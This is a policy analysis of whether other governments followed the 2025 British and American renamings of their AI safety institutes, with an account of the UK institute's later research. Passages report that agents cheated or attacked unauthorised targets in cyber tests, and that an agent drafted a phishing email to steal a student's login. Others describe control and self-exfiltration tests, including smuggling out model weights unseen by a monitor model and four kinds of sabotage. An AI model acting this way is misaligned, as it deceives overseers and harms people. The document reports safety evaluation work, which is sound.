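# Whether other countries followed the 2025 renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes

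## The AI safety institutes and the two name changes of 2025

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate the companies that build them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and a year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such bodies. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on 3 June the American government announced that its institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

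The other members, including Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, could copy the British change, copy the American one, or keep safety as the stated purpose of their institutes. Their choices are some evidence of how deep the agreement of 2023 and 2024 was. A government that had set up an institute because it feared what advanced models might do had little reason to reword its purpose when Britain did, and less than a government that had joined mainly to align itself with Britain and the United States.

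### What an institute does

The British, American and Japanese institutes set the pattern for others. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that all three were government bodies that relied on technical staff, worked only on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Their research, standards work and international cooperation all centred on evaluation, which means testing models to learn what they can do and how they behave. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave its institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It also said the institute would not certify any system as safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

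Three months after its launch, the British AI Safety Institute (2024) described several methods for testing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. The one that takes the least effort is a set of questions that a computer can put to many models and score. When staff put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. Such scores are broad but shallow, so the next step is red-teaming, in which specialists spend time with a model trying to draw out dangerous knowledge and break its safeguards. In early work with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke the safeguards immediately, and more elaborate attacks took a couple of hours. Human uplift studies measure how much a model adds to what a person with bad intentions could already do using, for instance, a search engine. The last method is to test agents, which are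 models equipped with tools and left to pursue a goal. At the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the institute showed work by METR, a research group, in which an agent received a single instruction to steal a student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a plausible email, but failed to finish setting up the account for sending it.

People use the word "safety" in the institutes' names more or less broadly. Engineers often keep it for accidents and use "security" for protection against people who mean harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces a wider use to the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which counts malicious use such as cyber-attacks and disinformation among safety risks. Writers also differ on whether safety includes bias and ethics, according to *The AI Safety Institute International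 Network* (2024), a study by Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The British founding paper put both safety and security in scope. If safety is read that widely, a move from safety to security keeps part of the old subject and drops the rest. English speakers do hear a difference between the two words. In Chinese, one word covers both ideas, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on Chinese technical vocabulary, uses the British renaming as an example of how the English words are not synonyms, even though the initials AISI stayed the same.

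### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

AI safety institutes spread through a series of summits. Britain set up a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023 and turned it into an institute around the Bletchley Park summit that November. The United States announced its own institute at the same time, housed in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Japan followed in February 2024. At about the same time, the European Union opened its AI Office, a regulator that also does the work of an institute. That spring Canada pledged money for an institute, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. South Korea announced its plans at the Seoul summit in May, where the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the idea of a network. CSIS recorded that Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not become founding members,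 while Kenya became one although it had not been among the members expected in May. On 21 November 2024 the network's ten members met in San Francisco: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. There they issued the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), which described their bodies as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. They agreed to work on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. The shared title implies a firmer commitment than the members had made. CSIS noted that weeks before the meeting, Kenya and Australia had not yet said whether they would set up an institute.

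### The British announcement

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference, a gathering on defence and foreign policy. Days earlier, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration that some 60 countries endorsed, as Thian reported at the time in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

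The UK government's press release accompanying the speech, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, made national security and protection from crime the founding principles of the British approach. The risks it named were help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects including AI-made images of child abuse. The institute would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's science organisation, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

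In the same release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons committee on science and technology. He wrote that it described the institute's focus better and matched what the public expected of such a body. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance, the checking of systems that organisations adopt. He said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He also cited Bengio's report in warning that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

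In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle listed the undermining of human control among the institute's research subjects and said that losing oversight of advanced systems, especially artificial general intelligence, would be catastrophic. The press release left out this warning, so anyone who read only the release would conclude that the government had given up on loss of control, the possibility that people can no longer direct or stop an advanced system. Kyle also assured companies that testing was no barrier to market access.

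Kyle's speech does not fully support the claim that the work would not change. The founding paper of 2023 had set four areas for early tests: capabilities that criminals or hostile states could use, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The speech covers all of these except effects on society, where the founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The AI Safety Institute had already tested for such bias. In one early experiment, it invented teenagers with various interests and asked a language model for career advice. When told that a teenager who liked French and History had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time. That fell to 13% when the parents were described as less affluent, and the model usually suggested becoming a historian instead.

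In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". He was right about weapons and cyber-attacks but wrong about bias. The loss of work on bias was limited, because by February 2024 the institute was already steering its work on society towards psychological effects and what people come to believe. Freedom of speech had never been among the four test areas, so Kyle's disclaimer about it closed no known programme and looks like an answer to a political suspicion. The criminal misuse team was an addition, and the AI Security Institute still lists alignment (getting models to behave as intended), control and influence on people among its research areas.

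### The American announcement

The U.S. Department of Commerce's strategic vision for the American institute, released in May 2024, set out two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, often argued that safety brings trust, trust brings adoption and adoption brings innovation. Under President Trump, the department reversed this order. Its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) puts innovation first and uses the word "safety" only in the institute's former name.

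Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The US Center would become industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. It would help companies write voluntary standards. It would also sign voluntary agreements with developers under which it could test their models for national security risks.

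The department said that in those tests the US Center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It did not define "demonstrable", but the three examples are dangers for which testers can write questions and tasks now. The announcement does not mention loss of control, or bias and other harms to society. Because the department wrote "such as", it did not forbid work on these risks, but the text gives no support to a director who wants to pursue it.

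Much of the rest concerns foreign AI. The US Center was to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It was also to check adversaries' models for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways in, or hidden behaviour that a signal can trigger) and "malign foreign influence". It would represent American interests abroad against other governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and work with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory to secure American dominance of international AI standards.

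Much of this had a precedent under President Biden. In its November 2024 fact sheet for the San Francisco meeting, NIST also announced a taskforce, led by the institute, to test models for national security risks. Its members came from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and other bodies, and it covered subjects ranging from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. The Commerce and State Departments, which hosted the meeting, were already worried about foreign rules in 2024, and hoped the Network would prevent a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation. Seven months later the US government still disliked the patchwork, but it now planned to push back against other governments' rules instead of settling a common approach with them.

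### Two different reframings

Each announcement is a reframing, meaning a change in the purpose a government states for its institute, whether or not the institute's work changes. The British reframing, called the security frame here, puts national security and crime first. The American one, called the standards frame, puts standards, industry and national competitiveness first while retaining testing for national security risks.

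| | UK institute, February 2025 | US Center, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Protect national security and citizens from crime, so that people trust AI and take it up | Strengthen American innovation and voluntary standards, while commercial AI stays secure by national security standards |
| Risks kept or added | Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; loss of human control in Kyle's speech | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons; backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI |
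| Risks dropped | Bias and freedom of speech, both by name | None by name; no mention of loss of control, bias or other harms to society |
| Partners | Home Office, Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, National Cyber Security Centre, Laboratory for AI Security Research | AI companies, the rest of NIST, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office, intelligence agencies |
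| Outward aims | Test models from any country and share the results with allies | Assess adversaries' AI, resist foreign regulation of American technology, dominate international standards |

Both governments kept tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks, and both gave defence bodies a stated part in the work. If another country did only these things, nobody could tell which of the two it had followed, or whether it had followed anyone. Features found in only one of the two institutes are more informative. A unit for AI-enabled crime, or an explicit statement that bias is a matter for other bodies, would point to British influence. Serving as industry's contact point, scrutinising rival countries' models or campaigning against foreign regulation would point to American influence. A government could adopt either set of features without the other. It could also give its institute a mission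 to promote industry and still call it a safety institute.

Other countries could probably adopt the security frame more easily than resistance to foreign regulation. Every member of the Network has police and a national security body that an institute could work with, with the partial exception of the European Union, whose member states keep most of those powers. Resistance to foreign regulation suits a country whose companies build frontier models. According to CSIS in 2024, nearly all the developers that the European rules on the largest models would cover were American. Kenya has no such companies to protect. The frame suits the European AI Office even less, because the office enforces the kind of law that the American government opposed. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" of AI in Europe.

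*Position* (2026), a paper on how far testing can support claims about safety, accepts that the two name changes had separate causes but interprets both as a move away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release as the main public theme. This interpretation fits the American text well but the British one less well, because the minister who made the change used the word "catastrophic" about loss of control in the speech announcing it.

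### First reactions

British critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, objected to the cut in scope. In LBC's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that the government might leave nobody to tackle harms it had promised to address through the institute. Kyle's letter to Onwurah partly addressed this concern by naming two programmes, but as he described them, neither tests frontier models for bias. The fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change disappointing, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

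Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, worried more about the institute's new partners than about the subject it had dropped. Khlaaf (2025) took the tie to the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She welcomed the prospect that the institute might examine the dangers of that use, such as models leaking sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear systems that were not ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. The government gave her point some force when the press release announcing the new name also announced an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to bring AI into public services, although a separate unit would run the agreement.

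The Center for Data Innovation also objected, but for the opposite reason: it thought the government had not moved far enough away from its focus on risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using the technology. This is closer to what the US government chose in June than to anything Kyle proposed. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the UK institute, defended the change, saying that the institute had focused on security from the start.

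In the United States, commentators disagreed over whether anything had changed besides the language. FedScoop, a government technology news site, concluded that the core responsibilities had survived, citing the security guidance, voluntary agreements and evaluations. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, saw national priorities shift from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public towards speed and global competition. Both can be right, because a list of tasks can stay much the same while the reason for doing them changes, and that reason tends to determine which tasks get staff when money is short. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group's president, Brad Carson, approved of the attention to security flaws and foreign models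 and asked Congress to provide enough resources and authority for the work.

Singapore had signed its own AI safety agreement with Britain three months before the Munich speech. Thian, in Singapore, wondered what would happen to such agreements, and to the Network, now that two of the earliest champions of AI safety were turning towards security.

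## What counts as following, and what it could show

A government can copy Britain or the United States in its institute's name, official task, or use of staff time and money. It can copy any one of these without the others, so each needs its own test.

### Name, remit and work

A country follows in name if, after February 2025, its institute replaces "safety" in its title with "security" or "standards". A dated decree, press release or official website is enough to show it. A body founded after that date also follows in name if its founders chose one of those words over "safety". The test does not apply to the European AI Office, whose title never contained "safety". It also works badly in a language with one word for safety and security, such as Chinese. There, only the official English title can change from "safety" to "security", and governments write English titles mainly for foreigners.

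An institute follows in remit when its government changes its official task. The evidence is a statute, cabinet decision, minister's letter or published strategy that can be compared with an earlier version. An institute that already tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks in 2024 was not following anyone when it did so in 2026. A statute is stronger evidence than a speech. Several documents are stronger evidence than one, since even Kyle's speech and press release differed on loss of control.

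A country follows in work if its institute's spending or testing changes. Such changes can show up in budgets, staff numbers, job advertisements and partner agencies, and in a count of published evaluations by type of risk. The count has a known bias because governments keep much of their national security testing secret, so an institute that moves towards security may simply seem to publish less. Work also lags behind announcements, because staff usually finish the projects they have begun.

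An old argument in sociology gives a reason to expect different answers from these tests. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, separated an organisation's formal structure from its day-to-day work. The formal structure is the plan of its offices, positions and programmes, linked by stated goals. Organisations often adopt parts of this structure because society regards them as proper and modern, and doing so brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the parts are useful. When the formal structure and the work conflict, organisations let them diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An institute's title and remit belong to its formal structure, and only its spending and testing belong to the work. A minister who wanted goodwill in Washington could therefore rename an institute without changing what its testers do.

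The same reasoning applies to the founding of the institutes. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the building blocks of organisations lie around in modern societies and take only a little energy to put together. By the spring of 2024 the safety institute was a building block of this kind, with a recognised title, a pattern of staffing and a summit at which to announce it. Some governments may have built one mainly to be associated with the respected governments that already had one. According to the theory, organisations that keep a structure for show tend to avoid close inspection of what it produces and rely on good faith instead, so a government that never asks its institute to account for its tests may not much care whether it runs any. However, *Institutionalized Organizations* is about organisations in general and does not estimate how often decoupling happens among government laboratories.

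### Four ways a choice can spread

Policy diffusion means that one government's choice makes the same choice more likely in another. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a 2006 symposium on the spread of liberal economic and political reforms, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett proposed that this happens through coercion, competition, learning and emulation, which other writers call imitation. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, measured all four in one set of data. They recorded when, between 1975 and 2000, each of the 675 largest American cities restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, or young people's access to tobacco.

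**Learning.** A government that learns looks at what a policy did elsewhere and adopts it if it seems to have worked. Shipan and Volden found that when local antismoking laws came to cover another 10% of a state's population, the odds that a city would pass its own rose by 49%. They could interpret this as learning because research had shown that such laws reduced smoking and few cities repealed them. They warned that it is much harder to say what governments learn from one another where evidence of success is scarce.

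Governments have very little evidence about the effects of renaming an institute, and no measure comparable to the smoking rate, which they can use to judge anti-smoking laws. The closest substitute would be whether the institute later got more money, better access to companies' models or more influence on ministers, which takes a year or more to find out. If governments follow by learning, those with enough expert staff to study the results should therefore move late, towards whichever frame had served its institute better. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons doubted that governments learn in the fully rational way described in economics textbooks, even about economic policy, because it requires too much information and inference.

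Governments can learn from failure too. A country that takes up a new frame also abandons an old one, and Gilardi (2016) points out that diffusion research can cover abandonment as well as adoption. In *Failures*, Volden (2016) studied abandonment in the American welfare-to-work programmes of 1997 to 2002, comparing the 50 states in pairs. When two states had the same policy and it failed in one of them, meaning that it did not get people into jobs, shorten the welfare rolls or reduce poverty, the other became much more likely to drop it. States learned from failures more often when the other state had similar politics, and more often when their own legislatures were professional. In *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, an account of the work by his university's Batten School, Volden made the stronger claim that only states with highly professional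 legislatures learn from failures.

Neither Kyle nor Lutnick reported a failure of that sort. Other governments could still have drawn the political lesson that an institute with "safety" in its title is at risk when power changes hands. They would then rename their own institutes early to protect them. The finding about similar politics doesn't favour one kind of government here, because Kyle served in a Labour government and Lutnick in a Republican one. A centre-left cabinet would presumably learn more readily from Britain, and a conservative one from the United States.

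**Competition** leads a government to act, or to hold back, because it fears losing business to others. This pressure lasts as long as its rivals' policies do. In the smoking study, a city's odds of passing a restriction were 14% lower if it had three neighbours of its own size within ten miles, all without restrictions, than if it had no near neighbours. Councils worried that diners would drive to the next town. Economic spillovers can also help a policy spread, for example when several places gain from using the same infrastructure.

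If competition drives changes to AI institutes, governments courting AI companies and data centres should move towards the standards frame after June 2025. But a safety institute usually has no power over companies, and its name costs them nothing. Garrett and colleagues found strong support for competition where investors can connect a policy directly with their returns, as they can with taxes and investor protections. A government competing for investment would have more reason to soften or delay an AI law than to rename its institute. Competition could still affect the institutes' work, because companies save effort if several institutes accept the same tests.

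**Coercion.** Countries can press one another through trade and economic sanctions, or through international bodies. Shipan and Volden instead studied how American states coerce their cities. A state law on smoking lowered the odds of a local one by 26%, and a state law that forbade local rules lowered them by 94%. A superior power can therefore be effective, but these figures do not carry over to sovereign countries, because no one can forbid them to act.

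If coercion explained the changes, the countries that depend most on the United States for trade, defence or advanced chips would move towards the American framing soon after a demand. Britain has far less leverage. The US Center had instructions to resist foreign regulation, which gives Washington a motive to press other governments about their laws but little reason to press them about an institute's name. A government that gave way unwillingly would probably change the institute's name and remit, which Washington could see, and leave its work as it was. It might also reverse those changes once the pressure stopped.

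**Imitation.** An imitator focuses on another government that it wants to resemble, whereas a learner focuses on the policy. Shipan and Volden compare imitation to jumping off a garage roof because an older brother has just done it. Imitation at first appeared to be the largest of the effects that spread from city to city. A city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest bigger neighbour had one. More than half of this effect disappeared when they allowed for the other mechanisms, mainly because cities were also learning from that neighbour. The remaining effect fell by almost half over two years, while learning and competition each lost less than a quarter of their strength. Smaller cities imitated more than large ones.

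If governments were imitating, smaller ones that had modelled their institutes on the British or American one should therefore have moved quickly and changed the name first. By October 2026, 20 months had passed since the British renaming and 16 since the American, so if countries behave like cities, most of those that were going to imitate had already done so. Countries may be slower, especially if they need a new law. In 2024 a government could copy Britain and the United States at once, because both had an AI Safety Institute. After June 2025 the two titles had only "AI" in common, so a government that wanted to resemble both had good reason to wait, a difficulty that few cities faced.

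All of these findings concern the spread of policies, whereas a reframing mostly changes words, which can also spread. *Policy Diffusion*, a study of how American states discussed smoking restrictions, found that some of the terms used in a state depended on how many of the states it was connected to already had such restrictions. The study did not test whether one government's language influences another's, as it would have to if other countries followed the renamings.

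### Similar moves without copying

If three members of the Network give their institutes more security work within a year of Kyle's speech, they may have followed Britain. They may also have reacted separately to a common shock, an event that moves several governments the same way even if none of them knows what the others are doing. One example would be the release of a model that is much better than earlier ones at breaking into computers. Gilardi distinguishes diffusion from convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike, though convergence may be a reason to look for diffusion.

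Shipan and Volden had to solve the same problem, since neighbouring cities often have similar voters and budgets. They controlled for each city's size, income, education and share of workers in health care, its state's smoking rate and number of tobacco lobbyists, and the year. Without these controls, they wrote, they could not have told whether cities influenced each other or only resembled each other. They had more than 30,000 observations from 675 cities over 25 years. The Network has ten members, and two of them made the changes that the others might have copied. That leaves eight cases, too few for any statistical control to work.

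The remaining evidence is in the details of each case. If a shock was responsible, governments should act after the shock, regardless of when Britain or America made its announcement, and governments outside the Network should act too. Their new documents should describe the danger in their own terms. Copying is more likely when a document contains something that the danger does not explain. For example, a government alarmed by AI-assisted hacking has no need to announce that its institute will not deal with freedom of speech, so if it does, its officials have probably read the British release. Officials' accounts are also useful, although ministers seldom admit to imitation and have good reason to describe it as learning.

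A shock and diffusion can also work together. An attack might convince a cabinet that it must act, and the cabinet might then copy the British model because it is the most readily available. Pressure to follow can also exist without any visible result. A government that wanted to please Washington but could not get a bill through parliament would look the same as one that had never considered following.

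### What a kept name says about commitment

The renamings of 2025 are not a reliable test of whether governments meant what they agreed to in 2023 and 2024, because sincere and insincere governments alike have reasons to keep safety as their institute's purpose and reasons to drop it.

| | Safety frame kept | Safety frame dropped |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep commitment** | The government restates the purpose, pays for the tests and accepts some cost for doing so | The government gives up the word to shield the work from hostile politicians, or to gain a share of security budgets |
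| **Shallow commitment** | Nobody troubles to revise an old document, and the institute has little to do | The government takes the new label for the reason it took the old one, to stay close to its allies |

The hardest case to interpret is a government that keeps "safety" in its institute's name but has little commitment to it. Renaming a public body takes work, because somebody must draft the decision, get other ministries to agree and explain it to the press. A government that has lost interest in its institute will not bother, and from abroad, keeping the old name looks like commitment to safety.

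Suppose, for illustration, that half of the founding governments were deeply committed, that 90% of these would keep the safety frame, and that 70% of the others would keep it out of inertia. If a government keeps the frame, the chance that it is deeply committed rises from 50% to only 56% (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35)). If it drops the frame, the chance falls to 25%. On these assumptions, changing the name is stronger evidence about a government's commitment than keeping it.

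The 25% figure depends on the assumption that few committed governments would drop the word "safety". If 30% of them would, the same share as among uncommitted governments, then keeping or dropping the word is not evidence of a government's commitment. The British case suggests that the share is well above zero. The UK institute no longer has "safety" in its title or bias in its remit, but it still lists alignment and human control among its research areas. A government can evidently be committed to some parts of what "safety" covered and not others. The rows of the table are therefore better read as a scale, and a country may be at different points on it for different risks.

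A commitment can also belong to one government and not outlast it. The Biden administration may have meant what it wrote in its institute's founding documents. The next administration had made no such promise, and it replaced the institute's name and purpose in less than five months. If an election leads to a change in another country, that change is weak evidence about what the institute's founders believed, but good evidence that they had done little to bind later governments.

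### When a dispute weakens a norm

Research on international norms, the shared expectations that states have of each other's conduct, offers a different way to judge depth. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, 2013) argued that whether a public challenge weakens a norm depends on what the challengers dispute. Many scholars had assumed that any challenge would weaken it. Disputes about a norm's application, meaning whether it covers a given situation and what it then requires, are normal because nobody can foresee every case, and they often make the norm clearer and stronger. Challengers may also dispute a norm's validity, meaning whether anyone should have to obey it at all. If these disputes become constant, more states stop complying, fewer object to violations, and the norm decays.

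In one of Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's two examples, governments have argued at length about when the "responsibility to protect", the duty to shield populations from mass atrocities, requires action, and those arguments made the norm more specific. In the other, the dispute over the ban on commercial whaling began with how to apply the ban but moved on to whether it was justified, and the norm weakened. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expected the most argument over norms that are abstract and that require states to act rather than refrain from acting. An expectation that governments should test advanced AI for danger fits both descriptions, so frequent argument over which dangers to include would not be a worrying sign.

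By this standard the British change was fairly mild. Kyle disputed which risks the institute should study, but he assumed that the state should study AI risks. Lutnick came closer to disputing the norm's validity when he objected to standards that limited innovators in the name of national security. He still kept voluntary testing, and with it the idea that a government should know what the strongest models can do. A country that copied the American complaint about safety standards would weaken the norm more than one that copied the British title.

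For Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, a norm is stable as long as compliance is fairly high and states still call a breach a breach. If the United States violates the ban on torture, for example, this may even strengthen the ban if other states condemn the violation or the United States claims a valid exception. Applying this to the institutes would mean looking at how other countries responded to the two renamings rather than at what they call their own institutes. If other members had objected, or if Britain and the United States had felt obliged to explain themselves to those members, that would point to a shared expectation. Kyle did explain the British renaming, but to a committee of the House of Commons.

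*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) later compared six norms and again found that disputes over validity are the ones that weaken norms. In the four contemporary cases, which included torture and whaling, states turned against a norm's validity when they thought the international institutions behind it treated them unfairly. In the two historical cases, privateering and the transatlantic slave trade, the challengers' relative power mattered. If power also decides the outcome for the institutes, an American challenge should be enough to bring down the safety frame, but if fairness decides it, the other members should keep the frame for as long as they feel the Network gives them a proper say.

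These findings may not apply to the AI safety institutes, because most of the norms studied had treaties behind them or long histories, although the responsibility to protect was still emerging. When Britain renamed its institute, the first institutes were 15 months old and the Network's mission statement was less than three months old. There may not yet have been a norm to weaken, only a policy that several governments happened to like at the same time.

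### Evidence that separates the cases

A decision to keep the "safety" frame is stronger evidence than a failure to change it, and a website that nobody has edited since 2024 is very weak evidence. Some governments will have had a chance to reconsider the frame after June 2025, for instance because they passed an AI law, published a new strategy or opened an institute they had promised earlier. If they wrote "safety" into the new text knowing about the British and American renamings, inertia cannot explain the choice.

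Spending helps distinguish a working institute from an idle one, whatever its name. It is best compared with the same country's earlier budget and promises, because a rich country can spend more than a poor one on something it cares about less. The use of the money also matters, since a large sum for "AI safety and innovation" may go almost entirely to computing centres and business grants. A government that drops the word "safety" but maintains its spending on tests for loss of control belongs in the upper right of the table, with those that gave up the label to save the work. If it also cuts that spending, it probably had little commitment to safety beyond the label.

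Law is harder to interpret. *Theories of norm strength and erosion in international relations*, a survey of the field, includes legalisation among competing explanations for why norms strengthen or weaken. When a parliament writes an institute's safety purpose into a statute, that purpose becomes harder for the next government to remove, so the statute is good evidence that the parliament was serious about safety when it passed the law. Years later, the word "safety" may remain in the statute only because no minister wants to use parliamentary time to remove it. A statute therefore needs support from other evidence, such as money or recent tests.

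Behaviour under pressure separates the cases best. In the invented example, suppose that Washington asks governments to drop the safety frame, and that 70% of the deeply committed governments refuse but only 20% of the others do. A refusal then raises the chance of deep commitment from 50% to 78%, compared with 56% when there was no pressure. Pressure can also come from within a country. A finance ministry may want to cut the institute, or a national AI company may want it to stay silent about a dangerous result. A government that publishes the result anyway gives stronger evidence of commitment than any title could. But a government that faced no pressure had no chance to show that it would resist.

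## What the British and American bodies did after the name changes

Both bodies changed their work as well as their names, so other governments could have followed them in either. After February 2025, the UK institute gave more attention to crime, but it also expanded its research on loss of control. The US Center changed more. Its published tests moved from American models awaiting release to Chinese models already in use, although its national security testing continued and later expanded.

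### The UK institute's research programme

*Our First Year*, published in November 2024 by the British institute's director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, described five sets of tests. These covered cyber-attacks, chemical and biological misuse, agents acting on their own, safeguards, and effects on society. The institute's staff had evaluated 16 models and concentrated on what they called the gravest risks, so the focus on severe dangers began before "Security" was added to the institute's name.

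Less than four weeks after the renaming, the institute warned in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems and that hostile people might misuse them. In May 2025 it published *Our Research Agenda*, which covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons, for example), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. A separate part deals with remedies, including safeguards. All five subjects from 2024 therefore survived in some form.

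Criminal misuse was the clear addition to the team's work. With other parts of government, the team wrote questions asking for help with crimes, such as running an embezzlement scheme without auditors noticing. It put variously worded versions to a range of models and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, an unsubstantial answer or a substantial answer. A high share of substantial answers meant that a developer had not trained its model well enough to refuse. These early tests used only text and a single exchange. They measured whether a model would comply, but did not include a human uplift study to show whether its advice would help a criminal.

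Three parts of the agenda dealt with loss of control. The autonomous systems team had built 50 tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model had to smuggle out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, while doing a legitimate job and without a second model noticing. The control team assumed a model might be working against its users and tested whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it. It planned to study four kinds of sabotage inside an AI company: stealing weights, stealing other secrets, running unauthorised copies of a model, and spoiling safety research.

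The alignment team worked on the most distant problem, how to keep AI systems honest once they are more capable than people. A body concerned only with criminals and hostile states would have no use for this research. In a post about its research agenda, the team wrote that no known technical remedy is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in most mental work. The team hoped to find "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that some claim about a system must be true if its training has run until it settles. Such proofs are useful only with separate evidence that training does settle, so the team also planned experiments.

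In 2025 the institute also began work on "societal resilience". It planned to track how people and businesses use AI and to look for large-scale dangers, such as overreliance, unstable markets where many agents interact, and disruption to employment. The human influence team ran experiments on persuasion, deception and emotional attachment to chatbots. Neither team planned to study whether models treat groups of people unequally. The closest item on the agenda was a study of deception, in which researchers wanted to know whether some groups are easier to fool.

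### What the UK institute published

A research agenda only states intentions. The list of posts on the UK institute's *Blog* gives a rough check on what followed. It has 25 posts from the year before the renaming, about two a month, and 72 from then until 26 October 2026, about three and a half a month.

The table sorts all 97 posts by risk, based on their titles and one-line summaries. Each post counts once, under the risk it mainly concerns. A grant or safeguard aimed at a single risk counts under that risk, and a model's misconduct during a test counts under loss of control. Posts that don't focus on a single risk are in the last two rows.

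| Main subject | 5 February 2024 to 13 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and loss of control | 2 (8%) | 18 (25%) |
| Cyber-attacks, cyber defence and crime | 1 (4%) | 12 (17%) |
| Effects on people and society | 2 (8%) | 8 (11%) |
| Safeguards against misuse | 1 (4%) | 6 (8%) |
| Chemistry, biology and other dual-use science | 1 (4%) | 2 (3%) |
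| Testing methods and tools | 6 (24%) | 12 (17%) |
| Several risks, partnerships, the institute itself | 12 (48%) | 14 (19%) |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Nearly every risk gained a larger share, mainly because so many of the institute's early posts were about the institute itself. Only seven early posts concern a single risk, too few to show whether the balance between risks changed. The later figures are large enough to rule out that the institute dropped loss of control, which is the largest subject in that column. This ranking depends on how the posts are sorted. Four of the 18 loss-of-control posts describe agents that cheated or attacked unauthorised targets during cyber tests, and if those counted as cyber posts, cyber and crime would lead by 16 to 14.

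Judging by the dates, the new name was probably not the main cause of the growth in cyber posts. In the rest of 2025 the institute published only two posts in that row, both about crime: one on how AI may enable future offences and one on AI-made images of child abuse. The other ten appeared in 2026. Models had improved a great deal in the meantime. According to the UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they could manage only apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023, but in 2025 they began to complete tasks that normally require ten or more years of experience. An institute with "Safety" in its title would probably have written about this too. However, part of the lag may be a delay in publishing, because the institute already had more than 80 automated cyber tests in May 2025.

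Secrecy distorts the chemistry and biology row most. The institute left the details of its dual-use science out of the agenda, and it said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that until December 2025 it had shared test results mostly inside government and with AI companies. An outsider can therefore learn very little from two posts in 20 months about how much of this work the institute does.

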